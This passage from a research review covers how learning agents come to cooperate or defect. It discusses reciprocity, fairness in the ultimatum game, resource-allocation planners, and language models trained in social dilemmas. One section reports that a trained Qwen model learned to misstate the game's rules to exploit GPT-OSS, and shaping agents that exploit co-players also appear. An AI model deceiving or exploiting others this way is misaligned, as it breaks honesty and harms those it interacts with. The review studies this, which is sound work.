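An agent has less reason to reciprocate if it rarely meets the same partner. Son and colleagues use this to explain why defection was more common in their denser networks. An agent with more neighbours plays fewer consecutive rounds against the same kind of co-player, which has much the same effect as a lower discount factor.

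How agents are linked affects defection, as well as how many neighbours they have. In one set of networks, Son and colleagues kept the total number of links fixed but replaced some links between nearby agents with links to distant ones. These shortcuts reduced the average number of steps between two agents. Mutual defection stayed below 60 per cent of interactions when that average was above 3.5 steps, but rose above 90 per cent in some networks where it was below 3. They think shortcuts let defection spread through the population before retaliation can stop it.

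Thirty-two agents could then choose their partners from the whole population, which would normally help cooperators find one another. Each agent saw a candidate's last one, five or ten moves. In half the settings, it also saw a number that identified the candidate.

Without the identifying numbers, mutual cooperation reached a similar final level for all three lengths of history. But it rose more slowly with longer histories, because they helped defectors distinguish agents that always cooperated from agents that retaliated. A defector that saw only one cooperative move couldn't tell which kind of agent it was facing.

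The identifying numbers reduced cooperation most when agents saw only one past move. Mutual cooperation then fell below 30 per cent of interactions, compared with more than 50 per cent when agents had the numbers and a history of five or ten moves. Son and colleagues attribute this to defectors having less to learn than cooperators. A defector needs to find only one agent it can exploit, while a popular cooperator has to learn to retaliate against each of several defectors separately. When agents rely on a partner's past behaviour instead of its number, what they learn from one defector also applies to the next.

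Weis and colleagues likewise found that identifying co-players led to defection, though in a different game and probably for a different reason. In both studies, agents cooperated more when they had to judge a co-player by its behaviour. But identifying co-players isn't always harmful, since an agent needs to recognise a partner to remember how that partner treated it.

### Teaching a selfish learner to cooperate

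A reciprocating agent might also teach an ordinary learner to cooperate. In October 2026, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues tested this in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* by pairing an agent they designed with a PPO learner trained only on its own reward.

The agent estimates the value of each action from its own rewards and trains a model to predict how the co-player will respond to it. It then approximates what the co-player would gain by applying its own value estimates with the roles reversed. Its cooperative policy adds the co-player's estimated gain to the agent's own value, and its defecting policy subtracts it.

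In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Suppose an agent predicts that its co-player will cooperate, and gives its own value and its co-player's equal weight. For a single round, the cooperative policy adds the two values, so cooperating scores 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting scores 4 + 0 = 4. The defecting policy subtracts the co-player's value, so cooperating scores 3 − 3 = 0 and defecting scores 4 − 0 = 4.

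The agent starts with the cooperative policy. After each step, it compares the value of the co-player's action with what it would expect from a cooperative partner and keeps a running total of the shortfall. If the total passes a threshold, the agent defects for a fixed number of steps, then resets the total and cooperates again. This resembles tit-for-tat, but it also works when a single move doesn't clearly show whether the co-player has defected.

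The switch turned out to be essential. When the agent always cooperated, the PPO learner exploited it and averaged 3.7 per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while the agent averaged 0.7. With the switch, the PPO learner came to cooperate, as the pair's total rewards show:

| Game | Two PPO learners | PPO with a pretrained reciprocator | PPO with a reciprocator still learning | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
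| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 | 20 |

In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a number. They earn more if both numbers are high, but each can gain by naming a slightly lower number than the other.

The PPO learner's change of behaviour is the stronger evidence because that learner is purely selfish, whereas the reciprocating agent's cooperative policy gives weight to an estimate of the co-player's gain. The PPO learner had learned to defect with a copy of itself, but it learned to cooperate with a partner that made defection unprofitable.

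Retaliation worked less well in a two-player version of Cleanup. The pair's total reward averaged 14 when both players were PPO learners, 18 when a PPO learner played with an agent that always used the cooperative policy, and 16 when it played with the switching agent. Results varied a lot across the five runs, so the order of these averages is uncertain. The switching agent usually retaliated by removing its partner from play for five steps, during which the partner couldn't clean. Morri and colleagues conclude that reciprocity helps less when the main problem is coordinating the work. They restricted the study to two players partly because an agent in a larger group can't always tell who defected.

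### Cooperation with strangers

Agents that cooperate with their training partners may have learned only that group's habits. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired price-setting agents from different training runs, most of their coordination disappeared. Tests of cooperation therefore have to pair agents with unfamiliar partners.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced Melting Pot, which made such tests systematic. Researchers train agents in a game, stop their learning, and put them in the same game with co-players they did not encounter in training. Sometimes the trained agents are the majority and have to deal with a few outsiders, and sometimes they are visitors who have to fit in with an established group. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) calls the ability to cope with unfamiliar co-players "social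 generalisation".

The first version had more than 80 such tests across 21 games. Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning methods, once on their own rewards and once on rewards shared by the group. Agents with shared rewards did worse on average. In Stag Hunt, for example, two of the methods scored similarly in training with either kind of reward, but agents trained on shared rewards did much worse with strangers. They had practised only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them.

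Clean Up was an exception, because only agents trained on shared rewards learned policies significantly better than random behaviour. Agents trained on shared rewards also tended to raise the returns of the strangers they met. The main Melting Pot score counts only the returns of the agents under test, so an agent that exploits strangers can outscore one that is generous to them.

*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed a later contest in which 23 teams submitted agents for 51 tests they hadn't seen. The top entries were more likely to do well where cooperation wasn't needed, while some lower-ranked entries showed stronger cooperative abilities. The winning team had written rules by hand for particular games, so its victory is weak evidence about what agents learn.

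Shaping methods have done better in this kind of test, though the evidence is limited. Duque and colleagues put five copies of an Advantage Alignment agent in Commons Harvest with two unfamiliar agents that overharvest. Its average score was 1.63, on a scale where 0 is a random agent and 1 is a selfish agent trained for the test. Such selfish agents did poorly in Commons Harvest in the 2021 tests because they failed to cooperate, so a score above 1 is less impressive than it sounds. The score is also for the best of ten trained agents, not a typical one.

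In 2026, Weis and colleagues trained agents that faced an unknown co-player in every episode. Before their policies settled, the agents began an episode by trying to extort the co-player, and cooperation rose if it was another learner. They mostly defected against fixed agents that didn't play something like tit-for-tat. Such an agent can cooperate with a stranger that retaliates, but it has no reason to cooperate with one that cooperates unconditionally.

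## Whether learners come to divide a resource fairly

Agents can preserve a resource and still divide it very unequally, as they did when one agent guarded the richest part of an orchard. In such games, what an agent takes also affects how much is left to share. The ultimatum game isolates fairness, because the amount is fixed and the players decide only how to split it.

### Why a maximiser should accept one fish

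Two players have 100 fish to divide. The proposer offers some of them to the responder. If the responder accepts, they split the fish that way. If it refuses, both get nothing.

In a single round, a responder that maximises its return should accept any positive offer, because rejecting it would leave the responder with nothing. A proposer that expects this should offer as little as possible. *Learning to Be Imperfect* (1995) gives the standard prediction, in which the proposer offers nothing and the responder plans to accept anything. This is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium that doesn't rely on threats that would leave a player worse off if it carried them out.

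An even split is also a Nash equilibrium. If the responder refuses anything below 50, the proposer does best to offer 50, and the responder then gains nothing by demanding less. The same is true if the responder's minimum is 30 or 80. Game theorists usually dismiss these equilibria because the responder would lose fish by refusing a low offer. But a learner doesn't work out which threats are credible, so it could settle on any of these equilibria.

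In *Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (Roth and Erev, 1995), experienced players approached the subgame-perfect equilibrium in two of three games with similar equilibria, but not in the ultimatum game. Simple reinforcement learning models reproduced this pattern, because proposers can stop making low offers before responders learn to accept them. When a responder refuses an offer of 5 fish out of 100, it loses 5 but the proposer loses 95, so the proposer has much more reason to change. Once low offers stop, the responder has no more chances to learn to accept them.

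### What Q-learners offer

In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of Q-learners to play the game repeatedly, with no reward for fairness. Scaled to 100 fish, the proposer could offer 30, 50 or 80, and the responder could set any of these amounts as its minimum. The players swapped roles every round and could see both choices from the previous round. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, most pairs settled on 50 and the rest on 30.

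The first stage of learning favours the even split. Both players begin by choosing at random, which gives these average payoffs:

| Number of fish | Proposer's average if it offers this | Responder's average if it demands at least this |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23 | 53 |
| 50 | 33 | 43 |
| 80 | 20 | 27 |

Against a random responder, a proposer earns most by offering 50, because it often gets nothing when it offers 30. Demanding 80 is the responder's worst choice. In the simulations, demands for 80 disappeared first, followed by offers of 80.

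In the second stage, a responder that had been accepting 30 sometimes tried demanding 50. If the proposer raised its offer, both settled on 50; otherwise, the responder went back to accepting 30. Pairs rarely changed after that, so the average offer mostly reflects how many pairs reached an even split, not how often each pair divided evenly.

If the proposer gives in after one refusal, a responder who refuses 30 fish loses them now but gains 20 in every later round. Refusing is therefore worthwhile if 20γ/(1 − γ) > 30, or γ > 0.6, where γ is the discount factor. For a low offer of L fish, the condition is γ > L/50. The simulations fit this condition well. At a discount factor of 0.6 and a learning rate of 0.12, pairs were about equally likely to settle on an offer of 30 or 50 fish. At a discount factor of 0.9, the low offer and the even split were about equally common when the low offer was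 45, and nearly all pairs split evenly when it was 10.

By the same arithmetic, a patient responder should hold out for 80, yet the learners settled on 50. Responders probably stopped demanding 80 before any proposer could learn to offer it. Zheng and colleagues varied the low and high options but always kept 50 in the middle, so their study can't show whether these learners favour an equal split or a compromise between two extremes.

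Even splits also depended on how the agents learned. At a discount factor of 0.1, only the 30-fish split persisted, because the responder gained nothing from holding out. When the learning rate was 0.9, each new round nearly erased what the agents had learned before, and even splits became unstable. Whether the roles were assigned at random or permanently made little difference. When 50 agents in a line each played their two neighbours, they still chose the even split more than 80 per cent of the time.

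### What the proposer can see

Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, found a more serious limit. In one version of their game, the proposer saw its own last offer but not the responder's last demand. When neither player was rewarded for fairness, both settled on 30. Proposers offered 50 about 85 per cent of the time when they could also see the responder's last demand, with the same learning rate and discount factor.

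This is probably because a proposer that sees a demand for 50 can learn to meet it in the next round, while one that sees only its own offers has to lower its estimate of the value of offering 30. The responder loses fish in the meantime. In real bargaining, a proposer often learns only whether the other side accepted, so the even splits in the earlier study may depend on unusually good information.

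Zhang and colleagues also gave both players a reward whenever their payoffs were equal. Each player kept separate estimates for its payoff and its fairness reward, then chose the action with the highest weighted sum. As the weight on fairness increased, the share of even offers rose from about 85 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Responders became more willing to accept an offer of 30 at moderate weights, then less willing again at high weights. The paper calls responders at moderate weights "forgiving", but at those weights proposers offered 30 only when exploring, so responders had few such offers to forgive.

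At the highest weight, agents were rewarded only for equality, and responders chose all three demands about equally often. If a responder demands 80 from a proposer that offers 50, both get nothing, which counts as equal. A reward for equality alone can therefore make agents indifferent to losing the whole resource. When only the responder had a fairness reward, a large enough one brought back equal offers, although the proposer still maximised its own payoff.

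Other learning methods also produce some even offers. In *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), neural networks trained by self-play on a simplified bargaining game began with low offers and moved towards fair ones, which were more likely to be accepted. The first player ended up offering half in 53 per cent of cases and a tenth in the rest.

These learners resemble people to some extent. Zheng and colleagues report that most human proposers offer between 40 and 50 per cent, and that responders often refuse offers below 20 per cent. But *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* warns that other models of learning and limited rationality may produce the same behaviour, and that few experiments directly test whether people learn by reinforcement.

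### When sharing is the greedy choice

A proposer in the ultimatum game has to share because the responder can refuse. Mazzolini and Celani (2019), in *Generosity, Selfishness and Exploitation as Optimal Greedy Strategies for Resource Sharing*, found that a greedy agent can have reason to share even when its partner cannot refuse. Vampire bats, which sometimes give blood to unrelated roost-mates, inspired their model. A bat fails to feed on about 18 per cent of nights and can starve after two nights without blood.

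Each round of the model has four steps:

1. Chance picks one of two animals to look for food.
2. A healthy animal brings back 100 units, and an exhausted one brings back nothing.
3. The gatherer either splits the food equally or keeps a larger share, such as 75 units.
4. An animal that receives at least 50 units is healthy in the next round, and one that receives less is exhausted.

Each animal maximises only its own discounted food. Mazzolini and Celani solved for the equilibrium strategies mathematically and did not train any learners.

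Suppose both animals are equally likely to gather. If they always share, each gets 50 units a round, worth 50/(1 − γ). A gatherer that keeps 75 leaves its partner exhausted. Half the time, the partner gathers next, neither eats, and both stay exhausted for good. Always keeping 75 is therefore worth 75/(1 − γ/2). The two strategies are worth the same at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.8, sharing is worth 250 units and keeping 75 is worth 125.

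In the general case, the selfish gatherer keeps a fraction (1 + δ)/2 of the food, and the animal that gathers more often does so with probability (1 + s)/2. The best strategies are:

| Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|
| Both keep the larger share | γ < 2δ/(1 + s + 2 max(0, δ − s)) |
| Frequent gatherer keeps the larger share, the other splits equally | 2δ/(1 + s) < γ < 2δ/(1 − s + 2δ) |
| Both split equally | γ > 2δ/(1 − s + 2δ) |

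If one animal gathers 90 per cent of the time and the selfish share is 75 units, both are selfish when γ is below 0.56 and both share when it is above 0.83. Between those values, the frequent gatherer keeps 75 units while the weaker animal splits its rare catches equally. This exploitation is an equilibrium because the weaker animal lives mainly on the 25 units it gets from the frequent gatherer, and so needs that animal to stay healthy. If the frequent gatherer took everything, the weaker animal would not have this reason to keep it healthy.

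If a selfish gatherer keeps three-quarters of the catch, sharing equally can be the better choice only when the catch is at least 100 units and less than 200. Below 100 units, half the catch is too little to keep the partner healthy. At 200 units or more, a quarter is enough, so the gatherer has no reason to give half. In both cases keeping three-quarters is best for the gatherer, however patient the animals are.

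This mechanism differs from the reciprocity in earlier games. The gatherer gives up 25 units and its partner gains 25, so γ could never exceed the ratio of the giver's loss to the partner's gain, which is 1. Sharing is worthwhile because it keeps the partner alive to gather food later. The animals only need to notice whether the partner is healthy, not remember past behaviour.

It is less clear whether the sharing is fair, because the model offers only two splits. If the gatherer could split a catch of 150 units any way it chose, it could keep its partner healthy by giving it 50 and keeping 100. Self-interest explains why the gatherer would give enough to keep its partner working, but that amount is half the catch only in special cases.

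### Learning to distribute a common pool

All the agents described above divide food between themselves and someone else. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) trained a planner that allocates a resource to people and keeps none of it. The planner's reward was the total that the recipients kept.

Four people played a game with a pool of 200 units. In each round, a rule allocated units from the pool among them, and each player decided how much to return and kept the rest. Returned units grew by 40 per cent, and the pool could never exceed 200. If the rule allocates all 200 units, the players have to return about 143 to refill the pool, which leaves them a total of 57 to keep each round. A player who returns nothing does better in that round at the others' expense.

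Koster and colleagues compared the planner with three simple rules. Suppose the pool is full and the players have just returned 40, 40, 20 and 0 units.

- Equal: each player gets 50.
- Proportional to the last return: the players get 80, 80, 40 and 0.
- Mixed, halfway between the two: they get 65, 65, 45 and 25.

The researchers first recorded people playing under such rules and trained neural networks to imitate the players. They then trained the planner on these simulated players with a policy-gradient method and tested it on new groups of people. Forty groups played under each rule, in games of up to 40 rounds, though the players didn't know the number of rounds in advance.

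| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Share of those with all four still active | Equality of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | All | About 0.9 |
| Mixed | 30% | All | About 0.9 |
| Proportional | 60% | None | Just over 0.6 |
| Learned planner | 65% | 55% | Just under 0.8 |

Under the equal rule, players could free-ride without receiving any less than the others, and the pool usually ran out. Under the proportional rule, a player who returned nothing even once received nothing afterwards and so could never contribute again, which often left only one player. People under the learned planner kept about 150 per cent more in total than people under the proportional rule, which was the best of the three simple rules on that measure.

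The planner divided resources more equally when the pool was large and more in line with past returns when it was small. It also cut off players who returned nothing, but typically for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer, which allowed them to start contributing again.

Koster and colleagues used this behaviour to build a simpler rule that mixes equal and proportional allocation. The weight on the equal part is (R/200)²², where R is the size of the pool. With 200 units, the weight is 1 and everyone gets the same amount. The weight falls to 0.32 at 190 units and 0.10 at 180. A player who returned nothing would get 50 units from a pool of 200 but only about 4 from a pool of 180.

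In a second experiment, the simpler rule matched the learned planner's total and produced more equal earnings. The researchers then trained a new planner on data that included games played under both the rule and the earlier planner. The new planner produced a higher total than the simpler rule, but earnings were again less equal.

### Fair, or only sustaining?

The planner's reward didn't include equality, so any fairness was a means to a larger total. In games that lasted to the end, groups that earned more also shared more equally, probably because a pool with several active contributors grows faster than one that depends on a single person. In games that ended early, groups that earned more were less equal.

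The equal rule scored about 0.9 on equality, although nearly all its games collapsed. The learned planner was arguably fairer, since it kept more people in the game than the proportional rule did and gave those it had excluded a way to return. But it also withheld resources from people when the pool was low, and its reward included no incentive to compensate them.

The players judged the simpler rule fairer and easier to understand than the retrained planner, and said they would rather play under it again, even though they earned less in total under it. The researchers had explained the simpler rule clearly, while the neural network is hard to explain, so the ratings may partly reflect how well people understood each rule. The ratings still matter, because people have reason to prefer a rule they can check when it decides whether they get anything.

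Experience with the planner seemed to help. In a further experiment, 80 groups played three games in a row. Totals rose from the first game to the third under the retrained planner but fell under the proportional rule, so the planner's advantage wasn't limited to beginners.

### Fairness across overlapping pools

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) extended the idea to networks of 50 simulated players. Each player has its own pool, which it shares with its neighbours, so a well-connected player belongs to many pools. The players tend to copy neighbours who earn more, rather than learning by reinforcement. A player whose resources fall too low cannot contribute.

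Equal allocation drove both cooperation and resources close to zero. Under proportional allocation, about half the players cooperated, but equality fell to about 0.35. In 200-step tests on networks with a few highly connected hubs, a learned planner brought cooperation close to 100 per cent, with an equality of about 0.7. Its reward was the players' average resources, so it was not directly rewarded for dividing them equally.

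The planner needed a lot of guidance to learn this. Without any, none of eight training runs reached 90 per cent cooperation. Imitating the equal and proportional rules early in training wasn't enough either. Seven of eight runs succeeded when the planner also imitated a rule that mixed the two according to the size of the pool, as Koster and colleagues' simpler rule does. The planner's success is therefore weak evidence that it would have found such a rule by itself.

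It also became unstable on some new networks in 20,000-step tests, and inequality rose. Oin and colleagues then approximated its behaviour with a simpler rule based on local resources and the number of neighbours. In pools centred on a poorly connected player, the rule sometimes kept more for that player. In pools around moderately connected players, it mostly rewarded contributions, and in those around hubs, it divided resources more equally when they were plentiful. The rule sustained high cooperation on all four types of network.

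Players can split every pool equally and still end up with unequal totals. Suppose three players stand in a line and each has a pool of 6 fish. Each end player shares its pool with the middle player, who shares its own pool with both end players. If they split every pool equally, each end player gets 5 fish and the middle player gets 8.

On the networks with hubs, equality was only about 0.72 when everyone cooperated and every pool was divided equally. The simpler rule reached about the same figure, but didn't remove the advantage of having more connections. Whether that advantage is fair depends on whether well-connected players should get more for contributing to more pools.

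### Optimising for the worst-off agent

A designer who wants a fair division can make it the objective. In Gallego's Cleanup experiment, a language model tuned the set-up to improve either the group's total or the outcome for the worst-off agent. Its standing instructions were the same in both cases and didn't suggest taking turns.

When the objective was the group's total, the programs gave some agents the permanent job of cleaning while others ate the apples. When the objective was the return of the worst-off agent, the programs shared the work among the agents in all four runs. In three runs, the agents took turns cleaning. In the fourth, they all switched together between cleaning and eating, depending on how much waste there was.

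Ten numbered agents could take turns cleaning by each adding its number to the current shift number and dividing by ten. If those with a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 clean, three agents clean in each shift, and each agent cleans in three of every ten shifts. Independent learners, unlike agents under a single program, would need a reason to keep to the rota.

Fairness reduced the group's total by an amount that depended on which model wrote the program. The loss was about 1 per cent with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, as reported earlier, but 18 per cent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. With Sonnet, the worst-off agent's return rose from −196 to 179 and equality rose from 0.66 to 0.91. Gallego attributes the larger loss to Sonnet's difficulty in writing programs that coordinate roles. Each combination of model and objective was run only twice, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

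The choice of objective made a similar difference when an automatic method changed only the prompt. With Gemini, equality was −0.10 when the method aimed for the total and 0.90 when it aimed for the worst-off agent, which also produced a larger total. The method had not found a good way to raise the total directly, so requiring every agent to do well may have led it to better teamwork.

In Gathering, the programs divided the apples almost equally even when the objective was only to maximise the total collected. Equality was above 0.94 in all four runs, and the worst-off of the four agents collected about 580 apples on average. The agents had no unrewarded work to share, and the programs could raise the total by sending each agent to a different part of the map.

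## Language models trained on their own reward

The small networks in the earlier games start by acting randomly, so they have no cooperative tendencies to lose. Language models have already learned from a great deal of human text, and most are also trained to be helpful. If a language model then trains on its own reward in a social dilemma, that reward can favour different behaviour from what the model learned earlier.

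In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues tested which of the two wins using group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method common in language-model training. The model plays several games from the same starting conditions, and GRPO compares each game's return with the average of the others. If three games return 20, 30 and 40, the model's choices in the third score +15 and become more likely, while those in the first score −15 and become less likely.

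### Three games for two models

Each game lasted ten rounds. One was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the actions labelled A and B. The prompts never named the game, because it probably appeared in the models' training text.

In Split No-Comm, two agents divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. An item is worth 1 or 10 to each agent, and both can see all the values. Each agent states how many of each item it wants, and if the requests for an item exceed ten, the agents share it in proportion to their requests. Suppose a hat is worth 10 to the first agent and 1 to the second, a book is worth 1 to the first and 10 to the second, and a ball is worth 1 to both. If both ask for everything, each gets half of everything, worth 60. If they split the balls evenly but the first agent takes all the hats and the second takes all the books, each gets items worth 105.

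Trust-and-Split adds messages between the agents. The two agents divide ten coins, and each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each agent sends one message, then both state how many coins they want. Both see the hands and requests before the next round, so each can tell whether the other lied. If the agents tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them more, each averages 50 per round. If both always ask for all ten, each gets five coins and averages 27.5.

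### Every model family became greedy

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with four to eight billion parameters by self-play, rewarding each agent only for its own return. All the models became greedy in all three games. In Split No-Comm, they asked for as much as possible of every item, even those the other agent valued more. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins.

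The Prisoner's Dilemma gives the clearest evidence that training removed cooperation, because every model started above the level of greedy play in that game. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before falling back. The Llama and Gemma models started low and moved directly to greedy play, so training had little cooperation to remove.

Pairs trained on the sum of both agents' rewards in Trust-and-Split earned 49.9 each, close to the maximum, but they had learned to cooperate unconditionally. The table shows the average reward per round for each pairing. The first two rows follow from the rules, and the third comes from trained agents.

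| Game | Both cooperate (R) | Greedy with a cooperator (T) | Both greedy (P) | Cooperator with a greedy agent (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Split No-Comm | 127.5 | 141.7 | 82.5 | 68.3 |
| Trust-and-Split | 49.9 | 50.6 | 27.5 | 17.5 |

In Trust-and-Split, greedy agents earned only 0.7 more than cooperators when playing against a cooperator, but 10 more when playing against a greedy agent. Fear of being exploited was therefore a much stronger reason to defect than the gain from exploiting a cooperator. Part of the cooperators' loss came from playing badly. A cooperator that always asked for ten coins with the winning hand and none with the losing hand would have averaged 25 against a greedy agent, not 17.5.

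### Exploiting a larger model

Piche and colleagues next trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 120 billion parameters and was kept fixed. After roughly 50 training steps, the smaller model began to earn more at the larger one's expense, and the gap kept widening.

Sometimes it did this by misstating the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, and that it therefore valued the coins more and GPT-OSS should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS accepted such claims and used its reasoning for arithmetic. With the losing hand, the liar gets ten coins worth 1 each instead of five, while the other agent loses five coins worth 10 each. Training on an agent's own return rewards this lie because it counts the liar's gain of 5 but not the other agent's loss of 50.

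Another trained model learned to exploit GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, though the researchers ran that experiment only once. Both OpenAI models date from 2025, were set to low reasoning effort, and could not learn from one game to the next. The result shows that size alone doesn't protect a fixed model from one that trains against it. Newer models, or the same ones set to higher reasoning effort, might not be exploited.

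### What Advantage Alignment changed

The researchers then trained the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with Advantage Alignment, the shaping method that favours a co-player after recent gains and punishes it after losses. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with unconditional cooperators, and lost only the first round to defectors. In the other two games, they averaged:

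| Co-player | Split No-Comm: agent / co-player | Trust-and-Split: agent / co-player |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 109.8 / 109.8 | 41.6 / 41.6 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 134.0 / 102.7 | 44.9 / 37.1 |
| Greedy agent | 82.0 / 86.5 | 26.2 / 30.0 |

The agents lost little to greedy co-players, but they took some advantage of unconditional cooperators. When the researchers trained a new agent on its own reward against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, it learned to cooperate, because acting greedily no longer earned more. Prompting was a poor substitute for training, since an untrained model told to play tit-for-tat did so in the Prisoner's Dilemma but didn't cooperate reliably in the other two games.

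To see which parts of the training mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time, with three runs for each version. The figures are average rewards in self-play:

| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No games against earlier versions | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No comparison within groups of games | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
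| No shaping term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the shaping term, the agents ended up greedy in every run, even though they still played half their games against earlier versions of themselves. Training with varied co-players was enough to prevent this in the small networks of Weis and colleagues, but their co-players included random fixed strategies, which probably differ more than an agent's own past versions do. Comparing games with the same starting conditions mattered most in Trust-and-Split, where random hands make returns noisy.

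Advantage Alignment isn't reliable yet. In both splitting games, two of the eight runs ended at the greedy level. In Trust-and-Split, the other six averaged about 46, and those two lowered the overall mean to 41.6. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo3 7B, a model from another family, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. They didn't tune the settings for that model, so the method itself may not be the cause.

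All the games had two players, so an agent could retaliate without harming bystanders.

### Do other training studies agree?

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) reports the same result with a smaller model and a different algorithm. The researchers trained pairs of Gemma-2-2B models (two billion parameters each) with PPO on 20-round games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every pair ended in mutual defection. In Stag Hunt, 90 per cent of runs settled on the safe, lower-reward option.

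One agent in each pair then became a shaper. It updated its parameters only after its co-player had updated five times, and it maximised its return over that whole period. It could therefore learn how its moves changed the co-player's later behaviour, without seeing the co-player's parameters.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper averaged 3.96 per round and its co-player 0.10. The shaper cooperated often at first, then just enough to keep the co-player cooperating, and finally hardly at all. The co-player would then have earned about 1 by defecting, so its training had failed to find the best response. In Stag Hunt, the same method brought both agents to 3.96, close to the best outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents cooperated with each other only after the shaper's reward was changed to make mutual cooperation its best outcome.

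In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), a Gemma-2-2B agent trained on its own points also defected. This is weaker evidence because its opponent played tit-for-tat, against which steady cooperation earns 3 points per round and steady defection soon earns only 1. Sandholm and Crites's Q-learners did learn to play optimally against tit-for-tat.

The training software may explain the difference. Tennant and colleagues used a standard library whose default version of PPO, according to Garcia Segura and colleagues, treats each response as a complete episode. An agent trained that way would get no credit for the cooperation its move brings in the next round, as if its discount factor were zero. Garcia Segura and colleagues wrote their own version to avoid this, and Piche and colleagues also counted rewards from later rounds. Short-sighted training therefore doesn't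 explain the defection in those two studies.

### Rewards for moral behaviour

Tennant and colleagues were mainly interested in whether a different reward would produce cooperation. They compared four, with these results against tit-for-tat:

| Reward | What the agent learned |
|---|---|
| Own points | To defect |
| A penalty of 3 for defecting against a co-player that cooperated last time | To keep to this norm almost always, and to cooperate in general |
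| Both players' points added together | To cooperate |
| Own points, with the same penalty | To cooperate about half the time, while keeping to the norm |

The payoffs account for much of this. Defecting against a cooperator earns 4 instead of 3, and the penalty turns that gain of 1 into a loss of 2. When both players' points are added, cooperating earns 2 more than defecting, whatever the other player does. The penalty alone doesn't explain the general preference for cooperation, because it doesn't apply when an agent defects against a defector.

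Results were similar when two models learned together, with slightly more defection under the summed and mixed rewards. Moral rewards could also partly undo selfish training. Agents that had spent 500 episodes learning to defect became more cooperative when the next 500 used either the penalty alone or the summed points as the reward.

As with guilt and envy in the apple games, cooperation learned from a reward that favours it isn't evidence that selfish learners would discover it. The more interesting test is whether agents apply the principle in games they haven't trained on.

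### Transfer to other games

Tennant and colleagues tested the trained models in four other two-player games, with new labels for the actions. Agents trained on the norm still almost never defected against a co-player that had just cooperated. Agents trained on the summed points always cooperated, even in a game where the group's total is highest when agents defect. They had apparently learned to choose the cooperative action regardless of whether it would help the group.

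Even the successful transfer may be less general than it looks. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games are too similar to show that the models learned a general principle. Further tests by Tennant and colleagues support the objection. When they swapped the meanings of the two training labels, the models couldn't adjust. When they used the old labels in unrelated prompts with no payoffs, the models often chose much as they had in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the new labels, the models may also have simply picked the lower number, which still marked the cooperative action.

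*Pedagogical Games* reports that a model trained with moral rewards on purely numerical games took up to 35 per cent fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. This happened only after training on repeated public goods games, not two-player reciprocity games, and only when the difficulty of the games suited the model's ability. If the result holds more widely, the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma that most of these studies use may be a poor way to teach a general principle.

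Cooperation learned from a shared team reward doesn't reliably transfer to new situations either. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine copies on tasks such as writing software. Every copy learned from the team's result. The researchers then took versions of the model saved during training and tested them on social dilemmas that the training hadn't included.

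| Test | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 150 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of endowment given to a public good | 49% | 81% | 31% | about 51% |

When agents could punish one another, they gave 94 to 97 per cent throughout. In an eight-agent Stag Hunt that needed at least six cooperators to succeed, cooperation fell from 98 to 56 per cent over training. The models' reasoning referred more often to the safety of the guaranteed payoff, but didn't become more openly selfish. In a shared fishery, by contrast, every version kept close to the sustainable quota, and the stock never collapsed.

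These agents trained with teammates who always gained from the same outcome, so they had no practice judging whether to trust someone with different interests. That could explain their caution, but Zarov and colleagues didn't train a comparable model on its own, so the shared reward may not be the cause.

### Training without co-players

Most language models learn to answer questions or solve problems, not to play against one another. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) examined whether this training also changes cooperation. They compared three stages of seven open model families: the base model, trained only to predict text; the same model after supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to imitate example answers; and a later version trained on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds.

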